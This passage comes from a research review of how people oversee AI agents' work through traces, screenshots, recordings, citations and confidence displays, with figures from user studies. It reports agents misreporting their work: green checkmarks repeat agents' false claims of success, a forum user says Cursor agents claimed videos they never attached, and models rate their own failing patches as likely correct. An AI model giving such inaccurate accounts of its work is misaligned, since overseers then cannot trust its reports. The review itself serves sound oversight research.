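| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Errors caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
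| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

According to counts derived from the published averages, participants caught the same number of errors with either interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the standard interface and none with the new one.

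Confidence ratings also became less useful for finding missed errors. With the standard interface, people felt less sure when they had missed an error (3.64) than when they had rightly accepted an answer (5.05), so checking again whenever they felt unsure would have given them a fair chance of finding the errors they missed. With the new interface, the two ratings were almost the same.

### What Hedges' g can show with 12 people

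Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so researchers can compare effects measured in different units. The average times taken to catch an error differ by 41 seconds, and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

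The 95% intervals are wide, so the study settles little. For time, the interval runs from a large saving to a slight slowdown. It covers only the people who caught an error, and across all answers the new interface saved just 12 seconds out of nearly four minutes. For accuracy, the interval runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, so the interface could help or harm. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a detection rate of 54% from one of 70% would require roughly 140 wrong answers per interface, and this study had 24.

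The rise in confidence is the clearest result, but its interval barely excludes zero. The result comes from 22 ratings by at most 12 people and was one of nine comparisons with an interval, so a larger study might not find it again.

The third study also can't show whether the interface leads people to check, because the researchers asked everyone to judge every answer. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have evened out the results. One admitted that in everyday use they "can shut [their] brain off".

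### Green checkmarks that repeat the agent's claims

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green checkmarks raised people's confidence. They had prepared the checklists by hand, deliberately following the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green checkmark. One participant said the agent seemed "100% confident" because of the mark. Another accepted the results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

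Participants often checked what was easiest to confirm, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In one task, the agent reported that no film with Isabelle Adjani met the user's criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. Every fact in such a report can match its screenshot even though the report omits the right film. All 12 participants felt that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one pointed out that they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

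A designer could reserve the green checkmark for requirements confirmed by something other than the agent's own text, such as the contents of the cart. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly propose that coding agents' claimed outcomes be marked when the log shows no action that verifies them. The pizza order would then have had a question mark until the agent opened the cart.

The assumptions are probably the more promising part of the design. They can reveal choices that a user would not think to question. In these studies, Magentic-UI consistently treated the family as Washington residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. At the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently treated them as non-residents. Two lines could have alerted users in the first study:

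> Not found: the ticket price for one child. The agent used an estimate.
> Assumed: the family does not live in Washington State.

Six participants in the second study praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, several participants said the assumptions would be more useful in daily life, where users know which ones are false. But two participants worried that a list was incomplete when it contained few or no assumptions. People wrote the lists in these studies, and an agent that generated its own could leave out the assumption that mattered.

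### Where a better trace does help

Redesigning a trace helped much more in a later experiment. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's steps as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, half with VibeTrace and half with the agent's ordinary text output. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the text, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

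The questions explain much of the difference from the Magentic-UI results. They were about what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it, and the record contained the answers. None was about whether the final result was right. In a separate trial of VibeTrace, a user saw three failed steps marked in red. One was harmless, and the other two helped show that the agent had not produced the requested web page because it had no tool for writing files. A clear trace works well for this kind of diagnosis but helps less when the agent has overlooked something and every step appears to have succeeded.

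*ReTrace* (2025) asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Showing the model's reasoning as a diagram instead of raw text made no clear difference. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 of 18 with two kinds of diagram. The questions were so easy that there was hardly any room to improve.

### How first-time users judge an agent's work

The participants in the Magentic-UI studies worked at a technology company. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people who had never used an agent. Each tried two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. They used Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent at the time, or Manus, a similar product that displays a detailed log.

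Some participants ignored the log and judged only the finished product. One said, "I just want the thing done, but not necessarily know how it's done." Others liked to follow the process but struggled, because important steps were buried in similar-looking paragraphs that went by too quickly. Still others were overwhelmed, including one who complained, "It's just non-stop spewing."

Participants who did read the log could not always tell normal work from a fault. One wondered whether "clicking element" was jargon or a sign that something was wrong. Another saw the agent writing web code for a slide deck and lost confidence in the result, although code is an ordinary way to make slides. A process can also look unreasonable to users who don't know the tools, and lead them to doubt good work.

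Fourteen of the 31 users encountered at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users did not realize that it had failed. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Users who don't know how fast the trace should move can't easily tell from a pause that the agent has failed.

Participants caught some mistakes by comparing the result with what they already knew. One doubted a rental car price of $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had listed courses that did not exist. This kind of check doesn't require a trace, but it catches only errors that look implausible.

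Users' general impressions were a poor guide to whether the work was finished. They gave Manus an average usability score of 90.6 out of 100 for making slides, the highest in the study, yet almost none of them were ready to present the slides without editing them. Shome and colleagues did not plant errors or count how many errors users missed, so their study describes how novices judge an agent's work but not how often they are right.

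More experienced users have trouble keeping up too. In interviews with software practitioners about agents for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". The study concludes that displayed reasoning supports oversight only when people can keep up with it and understand it. It also cites earlier work in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

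## Screenshots, recordings and live pages offered as proof

Few users want to read a full trace, so the makers of coding agents have begun attaching shorter pieces of evidence to the result. When Google (2025) launched Antigravity, a program for developing software with agents, it told users to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", arguing that scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious. Antigravity's agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which are supposed to let users check the agent's logic "at a glance". Users can comment on an artifact, as they would on a shared document, while the agent keeps working.

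A glance at a screenshot may be enough to notice a button in the wrong place. But some of these artifacts contain only the agent's own statements. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent writes a plan and a task list before the code, and a walkthrough afterward to explain what it did. A neatly formatted plan is no better as evidence than the same sentences in a closing report. Code changes, screenshots and recordings are more useful because they show some of the work.

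### What the products attach

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the company's coding agent provides "verifiable evidence" through citations, which link claims about tests in its closing report to lines of the terminal log. OpenAI's published instructions tell the model to add the citations itself and make sure they are relevant. The cited lines are therefore real output, but the model chooses which ones the user sees. OpenAI still considers it essential for users to review all the code themselves.

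GitHub's Copilot agent can test a web page in a browser and include a screenshot in the pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a similar feature. GitHub has since made the full record easier to reach by giving each of the agent's commits a permanent link to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

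The coding tool Cursor attaches videos, screenshots and logs. Users can also take over the agent's remote desktop and try the software themselves, according to Cursor's *Capabilities*. The coding agent Devin makes a "minimal, focused test plan", records itself carrying it out and annotates the key moments, according to Devin's *Testing and recordings*. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* calls its trimmed and annotated video "concrete proof of the result". The announcements from Google, OpenAI and Cursor give no figures on whether users find more errors with these attachments.

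### An attempted edit and a saved file

An agent's log can show that it tried to change a file, but only checking the file afterwards shows whether the change was made. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an AI system that judges whether a computer-use agent has completed its task. The system labels evidence "attested" if it is an observation of the file, screen or database in question, and "asserted" if it records only what the agent intended or claimed, such as a "done" message or a screenshot taken before the click being checked. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but cannot establish on its own that the agent met a requirement.

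Attested evidence has limits too. A screenshot of an edited document shows the new text on the screen, but the program may not have saved it. The same reasoning applies to the attachments that users receive:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or task list | What the agent intended or says it finished | Whether any of it happened |
| Action log | That the agent issued a command | Whether the command had the intended effect |
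| Test output | That the code passed those tests | Requirements that no test covers |
| Screenshot after the action | What was on the screen at that moment | Anything off the screen, and whether the program saved it |
| Recording | How the software behaved in the cases the agent tried | Other cases, and changes made after the recording |
| Later reading of the saved file | What the file contained at that time | Whether the user wanted that content |
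| Live page | What the page contains now | What the agent saw, if the page has since changed |

Sun and colleagues compared their system with an AI judge that could use only the observations supplied to it. On a set of Android tasks, the judge accepted 15.4% of the failed attempts as successes, and their system accepted 7.7%. On a set of desktop tasks, the figures were 27.9% and 13.9%. Some of this improvement arose because their system reached no verdict on about a fifth of the attempts, and the researchers counted those as rejections.

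A third method, in which a model wrote a program to inspect the device's files and settings, accepted 16.9% of the failed Android attempts and 25.9% of the failed desktop ones. That is about as many as the first judge accepted, so access to saved files was not enough by itself. Such a program can easily read a file that doesn't show whether the task was done. These results are about automated judges, but a user who opens the wrong file will have the same problem.

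### What a recording leaves out

In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins describe asking an agent to replace a fixed label with one that reports the number of problems in a file, either "No linter errors" or "Found N errors". The agent chose to record tests of a clean file and a file with several errors. Neither test shows whether a file with exactly one error would produce "Found 1 errors". That would be a trivial mistake, but a viewer can miss a serious one in the same way. The viewer sees the software work and has to think of the missing case, much like the programmers who had to think of testing a refund.

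In another example, the agent added links to the source code of plugins and recorded itself clicking them. To reach the page on its own machine, it bypassed a setting that kept the page hidden, then undid the change before submitting the code. This was a sensible way to test, but the video shows a slightly different version of the program from the one under review. Yang and colleagues advise that a closing report name the version it refers to, which would be just as useful for a video.

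Trimming a recording saves the viewer time, since much of an agent's session is waiting. It could also remove a brief error message or a failed first attempt, so viewers need a way to open the uncut version. Sometimes there is no recording. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user reported that agents had claimed to record a video or take a screenshot but never included it, or had included a broken link.

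### How HANSEL picks and restores the pages that matter

*HANSEL* instead gives users of web agents live pages to explore. Its designers first examined records of 96 web tasks to find out how much of an agent's trace a user needs. Two researchers marked each step needed to trace or verify the answer, such as a search, a filter setting or a price. Tasks took an average of 12.26 steps, of which the researchers marked an average of 3.09. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

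The system finds these parts automatically once the agent has finished:

1. It converts the log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the page's address.
2. It groups consecutive steps on the same page.
3. It gives a language model the user's request, the agent's answer and the grouped steps. The model selects the pages that the answer relied on, and the details to highlight on each.
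4. It opens the selected pages in live browser windows and repeats the agent's typing, clicks and scrolling there, which restores the search terms, filters and scroll position.
5. It highlights the selected details in red.

In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. An ordinary link might have opened the website without the agent's search settings. With HANSEL, the user could see that the location was wrong, correct it on the page and get a new list that was still limited to student housing and sorted by price.

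The designers compared the pages the system selected with those the two researchers had marked as relevant. The system selected 227 pages, of which 182 were relevant (80.2% precision), and missed 29 of the 211 relevant pages (86.3% recall). An irrelevant page takes the user a few seconds to view, but a missed page may be the one with the error. The 29 missed pages could affect up to three in ten of the 96 tasks.

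If the system had left out the Detroit search and selected only the apartment's page, the user would have seen a real apartment at a real price and might not have noticed that the search covered the wrong city. The full trace could have revealed the mistake, but a user who trusts the selected page has little reason to open the trace.

The recall figure also covers only pages that the agent visited. If the agent never opened the listing for a cheaper apartment, even a perfect selection of evidence cannot include it. But an empty selection can be a useful warning. One agent, asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from memory, so there was no page to show as evidence.

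If the rent has changed since the agent's visit, the user can't tell from the live page whether the agent misread the price. A screenshot from the time of the visit would show the price the agent saw.

### Faster checking and higher confidence

The HANSEL experiment had 14 participants, recruited from a university. Each worked on eight tasks, with five minutes allowed for each, using HANSEL for four and an ordinary interface for the other four. The ordinary interface showed the agent's answer with links to the pages it had visited, and both interfaces included the full trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had to submit the right answer, either by accepting the agent's or correcting it.

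| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, correctly completed tasks only | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Perceived effort, correctly completed tasks only (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Right answers submitted, all tasks | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Right answers submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Right answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
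| Confidence in the submitted answer (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

The 37-second saving comes from the 88 tasks that participants completed correctly. Leaving out the others makes sense, because accepting a wrong answer quickly is not efficient checking. But it also means the two averages come from somewhat different people and tasks. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the saving was 43 seconds in the correct tasks and 45 seconds in all 112, so the choice of tasks does not explain it.

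The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants who noticed an error but could not find the right answer in time were also counted as wrong, so participants may have noticed more errors than the table shows. Even so, participants using HANSEL failed to correct about a third of the agent's wrong answers, although they had been told to submit a correct answer and a researcher was watching.

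With HANSEL, participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. In the Magentic-UI study, confidence also rose with the checklists when participants missed errors. Some HANSEL participants mainly looked at whether the agent had taken the expected actions and did not carefully examine whether those actions were right. HANSEL also changed where people began. They went straight to a browser and did the task themselves in 10 of the 42 tasks they completed correctly with the ordinary interface, but in none of the 46 they completed correctly with HANSEL. Redoing the task is slow, but it doesn't depend on which pages the agent chose or what the system selected.

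### Citations that people seldom open

Participants in the HANSEL study opened the evidence every time, but they had been asked to verify the answers. Research on citations in chatbot answers is a better guide to what happens when checking is optional. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, chosen at random. Some people got search results that matched the answer as citations, while others got citations taken from answers to other people's questions.

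Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation therefore had nearly the whole effect of five.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, a rise of only about 0.13 points that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all of these differences look more certain than they are.

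A larger experiment provides better evidence that worthless references can raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search results to a sample of US adults, as part of a study with 4,927 participants. References raised trust and willingness to share the answer, with no detectable difference between valid references and broken or invented ones. The effect was clear for only three of the nine topics. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some inspection as well as trust.

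Participants in the smaller experiment checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, as a check, so a check does not mean that anyone read the source. Over the whole session, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least one. This was more common among people who saw five citations per answer (59 of 101) than among those who saw one (24 of 96).

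People who checked an answer's citations tended to trust it less. This is only a correlation: they may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or started doubting it after seeing an irrelevant address. Surprisingly, people who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. The study planted no errors in the answers, so it can't show whether checking helped people find them.

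*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and also found low use of references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Users were still satisfied with the chatbots' answers.

Evidence that users never open can change what they believe, but it can't help them find errors. Suppose a recording would reveal 80% of an agent's errors to anyone who watched it. If users play the recording for one result in ten, they will catch about 8% of the errors, but the attachment may make all users a little more confident. We don't know whether developers treat an agent's videos the way people treat citations. The agent's makers could find out by counting how often reviewers had played the video attached to a change that later proved faulty.

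### Evidence that is worth opening

Evidence is most useful when it doesn't depend on the agent's account. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested this with people who judged whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly from documents. They saw the full source text, selected passages from it or an explanation written by a language model. People judged about as accurately with the passages as with the full text, and took less time. The explanations were also quick to use, but they made people less likely to detect errors. Unlike the explanations, the passages let people compare the tool's answer with the source's wording.

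Evidence also has to be easy to inspect. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), the documents opened beside the claim and the AI's verdict. About two-thirds of participants opened all of them, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. The studies differ in other ways, and its participants' task was to check facts, so the placement may not explain the whole difference. But if users opened the recording in the example above two-thirds of the time, it would expose about 53% of the errors instead of 8%.

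Making evidence quicker to check can make it less independent of the agent. HANSEL saves users time by having a model choose which pages to show, but the model works from the agent's own log and answer. Designers can limit this problem by keeping the full trace available and letting users search beyond the selected pages, as HANSEL does, though users still have to decide to do so.

The evidence also has to bear on a requirement of the task, and a large collection of attachments can hide the fact that one requirement has none. VeriCUA deals with this by listing the requirements first and marking each as met, unmet or unknown. A computer-use agent could present its evidence to users in the same way. For the printer cartridge that has to arrive by Friday, the result might read:

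> The shop's order page shows that the black cartridge was ordered and will arrive by Friday. There is no evidence that it fits the office printer, because the agent did not know the printer's model.

The first two lines link to a page the agent did not write. The third has nothing to open, but it tells the user to look at the printer.

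## Confidence and uncertainty displays

The line about the printer is useful because it shows the user what nobody has checked. A confidence display is meant to give a similar warning automatically with every result. It may be a figure such as "90% sure", a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", or shading on doubtful words.

Users disagree about what a confidence percentage means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." This person treated the figure like the "academically verified" label on the economics materials, although nobody had verified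 the answer.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Some displays calculate a word's uncertainty from the probabilities the language model gave it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) scored each word by taking the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. A word with two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, which the display shows as 40% uncertainty.

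A word's probability reflects how predictable it is in its context, so a common misconception can have a very high probability. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had a model pick puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The model gave its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% were right. A correct word can also have a low probability because many others would work, as when a model names a new variable in a program.

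A program can instead ask the model how sure it is. The same model produces the answer, so if it misread the task, it may well judge the result by the same misreading. Seeing a plausible result can also make the model more confident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any code existed, the model put the chance of success at 45% because it could not confirm the exact name of a setting. After seeing a finished patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

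The remaining method is to run the same request several times and see how often the answers agree. This exposes guesses that change from run to run, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. The formula is meant to measure consistency separately from success, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the agent's answers are correct.

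Agreement between different models can mislead too. Kaddour and colleagues had three models forecast whether coding tasks would succeed. All three made the same forecast for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

### Calibrated scores that don't show what to check

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 80% of the results marked "80%" are right. But if 70 of an agent's 100 results are right, a display that shows "70%" for every result is calibrated without helping the user find the 30 that are wrong. To do that, the display has to give wrong results lower scores than right ones, which researchers call discrimination.

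Kaddour and colleagues measured both on 100 programming tasks. Each model estimated the chance that a finished patch it had written was correct. The last two columns show how often a randomly chosen correct patch would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Discrimination, ordinary review | Discrimination, told to find bugs |
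|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The models were badly overconfident, and their confidence estimates barely distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. Telling them to look for bugs first made them less overconfident. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 or 12 points for both correct and wrong patches, which improved its calibration but didn't make it better at spotting failures. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for wrong patches, but with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

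If a team accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% and reviewed the rest, it would accept 72% of the failing patches with the ordinary prompt and 45% with the bug-finding prompt. The bug-finding prompt can also produce a reason for its estimate. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a patch 85%, while the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% and explained that a later step in the program would drop the new data field. A programmer can check that explanation in a minute, but the 25% alone doesn't show where to look.

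Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their own finished tasks. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

### Four versions of the same medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how people respond to such scores. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, with links to sources and a web search panel beside them. The participants all used AI already, and people with medical jobs could not take part. Each of the four groups had 48 people:

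- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- One saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, as a red bar.
- One saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- One saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Step scores | Highlighted words |
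|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Gave the right final answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

In one study, highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose about as much for right answers (5.9 points) as for wrong ones (5.6), so the highlights made people more likely to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The rise in agreement was statistically significant, but the study compared about a dozen outcomes across the groups, so the finding needs to be replicated.

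The single score did no better, although it contained useful information. The displayed uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. If an answer to a yes-or-no question is 87% likely to be wrong, the opposite answer is probably right, but few people seem to have read the score that way. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined."

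### When the display replaces an outside check

When participants saw step scores, they opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often (on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%) and said more often that they had based their answer on the AI's.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that examining the arguments and scores in the detailed display felt like verification, so people saw less need to look elsewhere. But the model that wrote the answer had also produced the arguments and scores. Participants' comments fit the researchers' explanation. Twelve people who saw step scores explained why they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw one score and four who saw highlighted words. One of the twelve wrote that the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

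Step scores may have mostly removed searches that would have confirmed a right answer, which is what appropriate checking requires. With step scores, people searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. Without any uncertainty information, they searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no reliable difference between right and wrong answers. It is unclear whether links had the same effect, because the published search rates for right and wrong answers (11.8% and 20.4%) can't average to the overall 31.8%.

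The experiment can't show that the amount of detail caused these differences. The single score and the step scores came from the model's own statements, while the highlights came from word probabilities, and each group saw a different kind of picture. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this design because real products would also need a different method for each level of detail. A diagram without scores might have reduced searching just as much.

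The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers did not correct its scores for overconfidence. The task also differed from agent work because a web search can settle questions such as whether a drug is approved for treating acne, but not whether an agent edited the right spreadsheet.

### Hedging in words

Expressing uncertainty in words can work better than giving a number. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. First-person hedges like "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate. Impersonal wording like "there is uncertainty, but" had less effect.

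Villavicencio and colleagues modelled their questions and measures on that study, so the topic doesn't explain why their displays failed to help. One possible reason is that a hedge is part of the answer and needs no interpretation, unlike a bar or a diagram. People may also have become warier of AI since 2024. Many of the 2026 participants who saw no uncertainty information said they checked anyway because AI had given them wrong answers before, which left less room for a display to increase checking.

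In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied checking directly in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure…" motivate users to verify an answer and can improve their experience. People who verified answers using the agent's explanations reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked its sources, but found the process more seamless. In contrast to the step scores, these findings suggest that a sign of doubt can lead people to look for evidence, but they do not show that people looked more often when the answer was wrong.

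In the largest experiment, confidence displays barely changed how accurate people thought answers were. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about a physics problem, plant care or the dose of a medicine. Some saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. They rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. The experiment measured ratings, so it could not record any checks that the low-confidence signs may have prompted.

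Users may not change their behavior even when their opinion of an AI clearly changes. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong" lowered their trust in it, but did not make them noticeably less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The result may not apply to warnings about factual errors, because users can look up facts.

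### Highlights in code

Highlights have been more useful when they mark likely errors instead of improbable words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with code that contained errors and came from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on low-probability tokens and once with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

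| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as the word that begins a function, and had no measurable benefit. Programmers finished faster with the other kind of highlight than with the low-probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

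Vasconcelos and colleagues made these better highlights by first having other programmers fix the same code, then marking whatever at least four out of six had changed. No product would have those fixes in advance. The researchers suggest that a company could train a general version on records of users' edits, but that version would make more mistakes.

Programmers also left more of the unmarked code alone. This was often sensible because much of it was correct, but the last row of the table shows how a highlight can make the rest of the code look safe. In one task, the only highlight was on a stray "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test, but the code still failed in a case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with this highlight stopped there, as did two of the eleven with no highlights and three of the ten with low-probability highlights, so the highlight did not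 clearly cause the mistake. Those with the highlight finished sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 and 9.1 minutes in the other two groups.

Something similar may explain why highlighted words increased agreement in the medical experiment, because those highlights also used word probabilities and a few red words leave most of a page unmarked. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more of its correct answers.

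### An AI that reports a finished move

No researchers seem to have added a confidence display to a coding or computer-use agent's finished work and counted how many users checked that work. The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues comes closest, because people had to judge an AI's report of an action it had already taken.

In the puzzle, a person who can see the target pattern describes a piece, and the AI picks one of 24 similar pieces, places it and reports back. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people, who took the person's role. They could accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a clearer instruction. Most participants could not see the board, much like a user who reads "Done" on a phone.

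| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

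The original message did not help people tell right moves from wrong ones. Accurately placed hedges helped a great deal, but the researchers used the correct answers to place them, and a real agent wouldn't have those answers.

Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did more harm than good. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by more than 18. People responded to the hedges, but the AI's stated uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors on the moves in this study.

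A further test suggests why. When the researchers added more look-alike pieces, the share of errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the AI's stated uncertainty hardly changed. It often switched to a look-alike and gave it nearly as much confidence as it had given the right piece. An agent that orders the wrong cartridge, one with a very similar product number, could report just as much confidence in its choice.

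The participants' decisions had no consequences, and the AI was right on only 36% of the moves in this part of the study, so the percentages don't apply to better agents. The comparison between the two kinds of hedge is more likely to hold, because poorly targeted warnings waste users' attention no matter how good the agent is.

### More checks on wrong results than on right ones

A useful display has to make people check wrong results more often than right ones. If it increases checking equally for both, a general reminder would work as well.

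Poelitz and colleagues calculated what would happen if a model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its usual level. The rule would flag 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones. Suppose an agent produces 100 results, ten of them wrong, and a display flags 60% of the wrong results and 45% of the right ones. About 13% of the flagged results would be wrong, compared with 7.5% of the unflagged ones. If a check takes two minutes, finds half of all errors, and saves an hour for each error found, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 6.7%. Both groups exceed that threshold, so every result is still worth checking, as it would be without the display. If the user assumes unflagged results are correct and doesn't check them, the display has made things worse, because four of the ten errors are in that group.

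A better display might flag eight of the ten wrong results and nine of the 90 right ones. Almost half of the flagged results would be wrong, compared with only 2.4% of the rest, so the user could check the 17 flagged results and skip the other 83. That would take 34 minutes and save four hours on average, while checking all 100 would take 200 minutes and save five hours.

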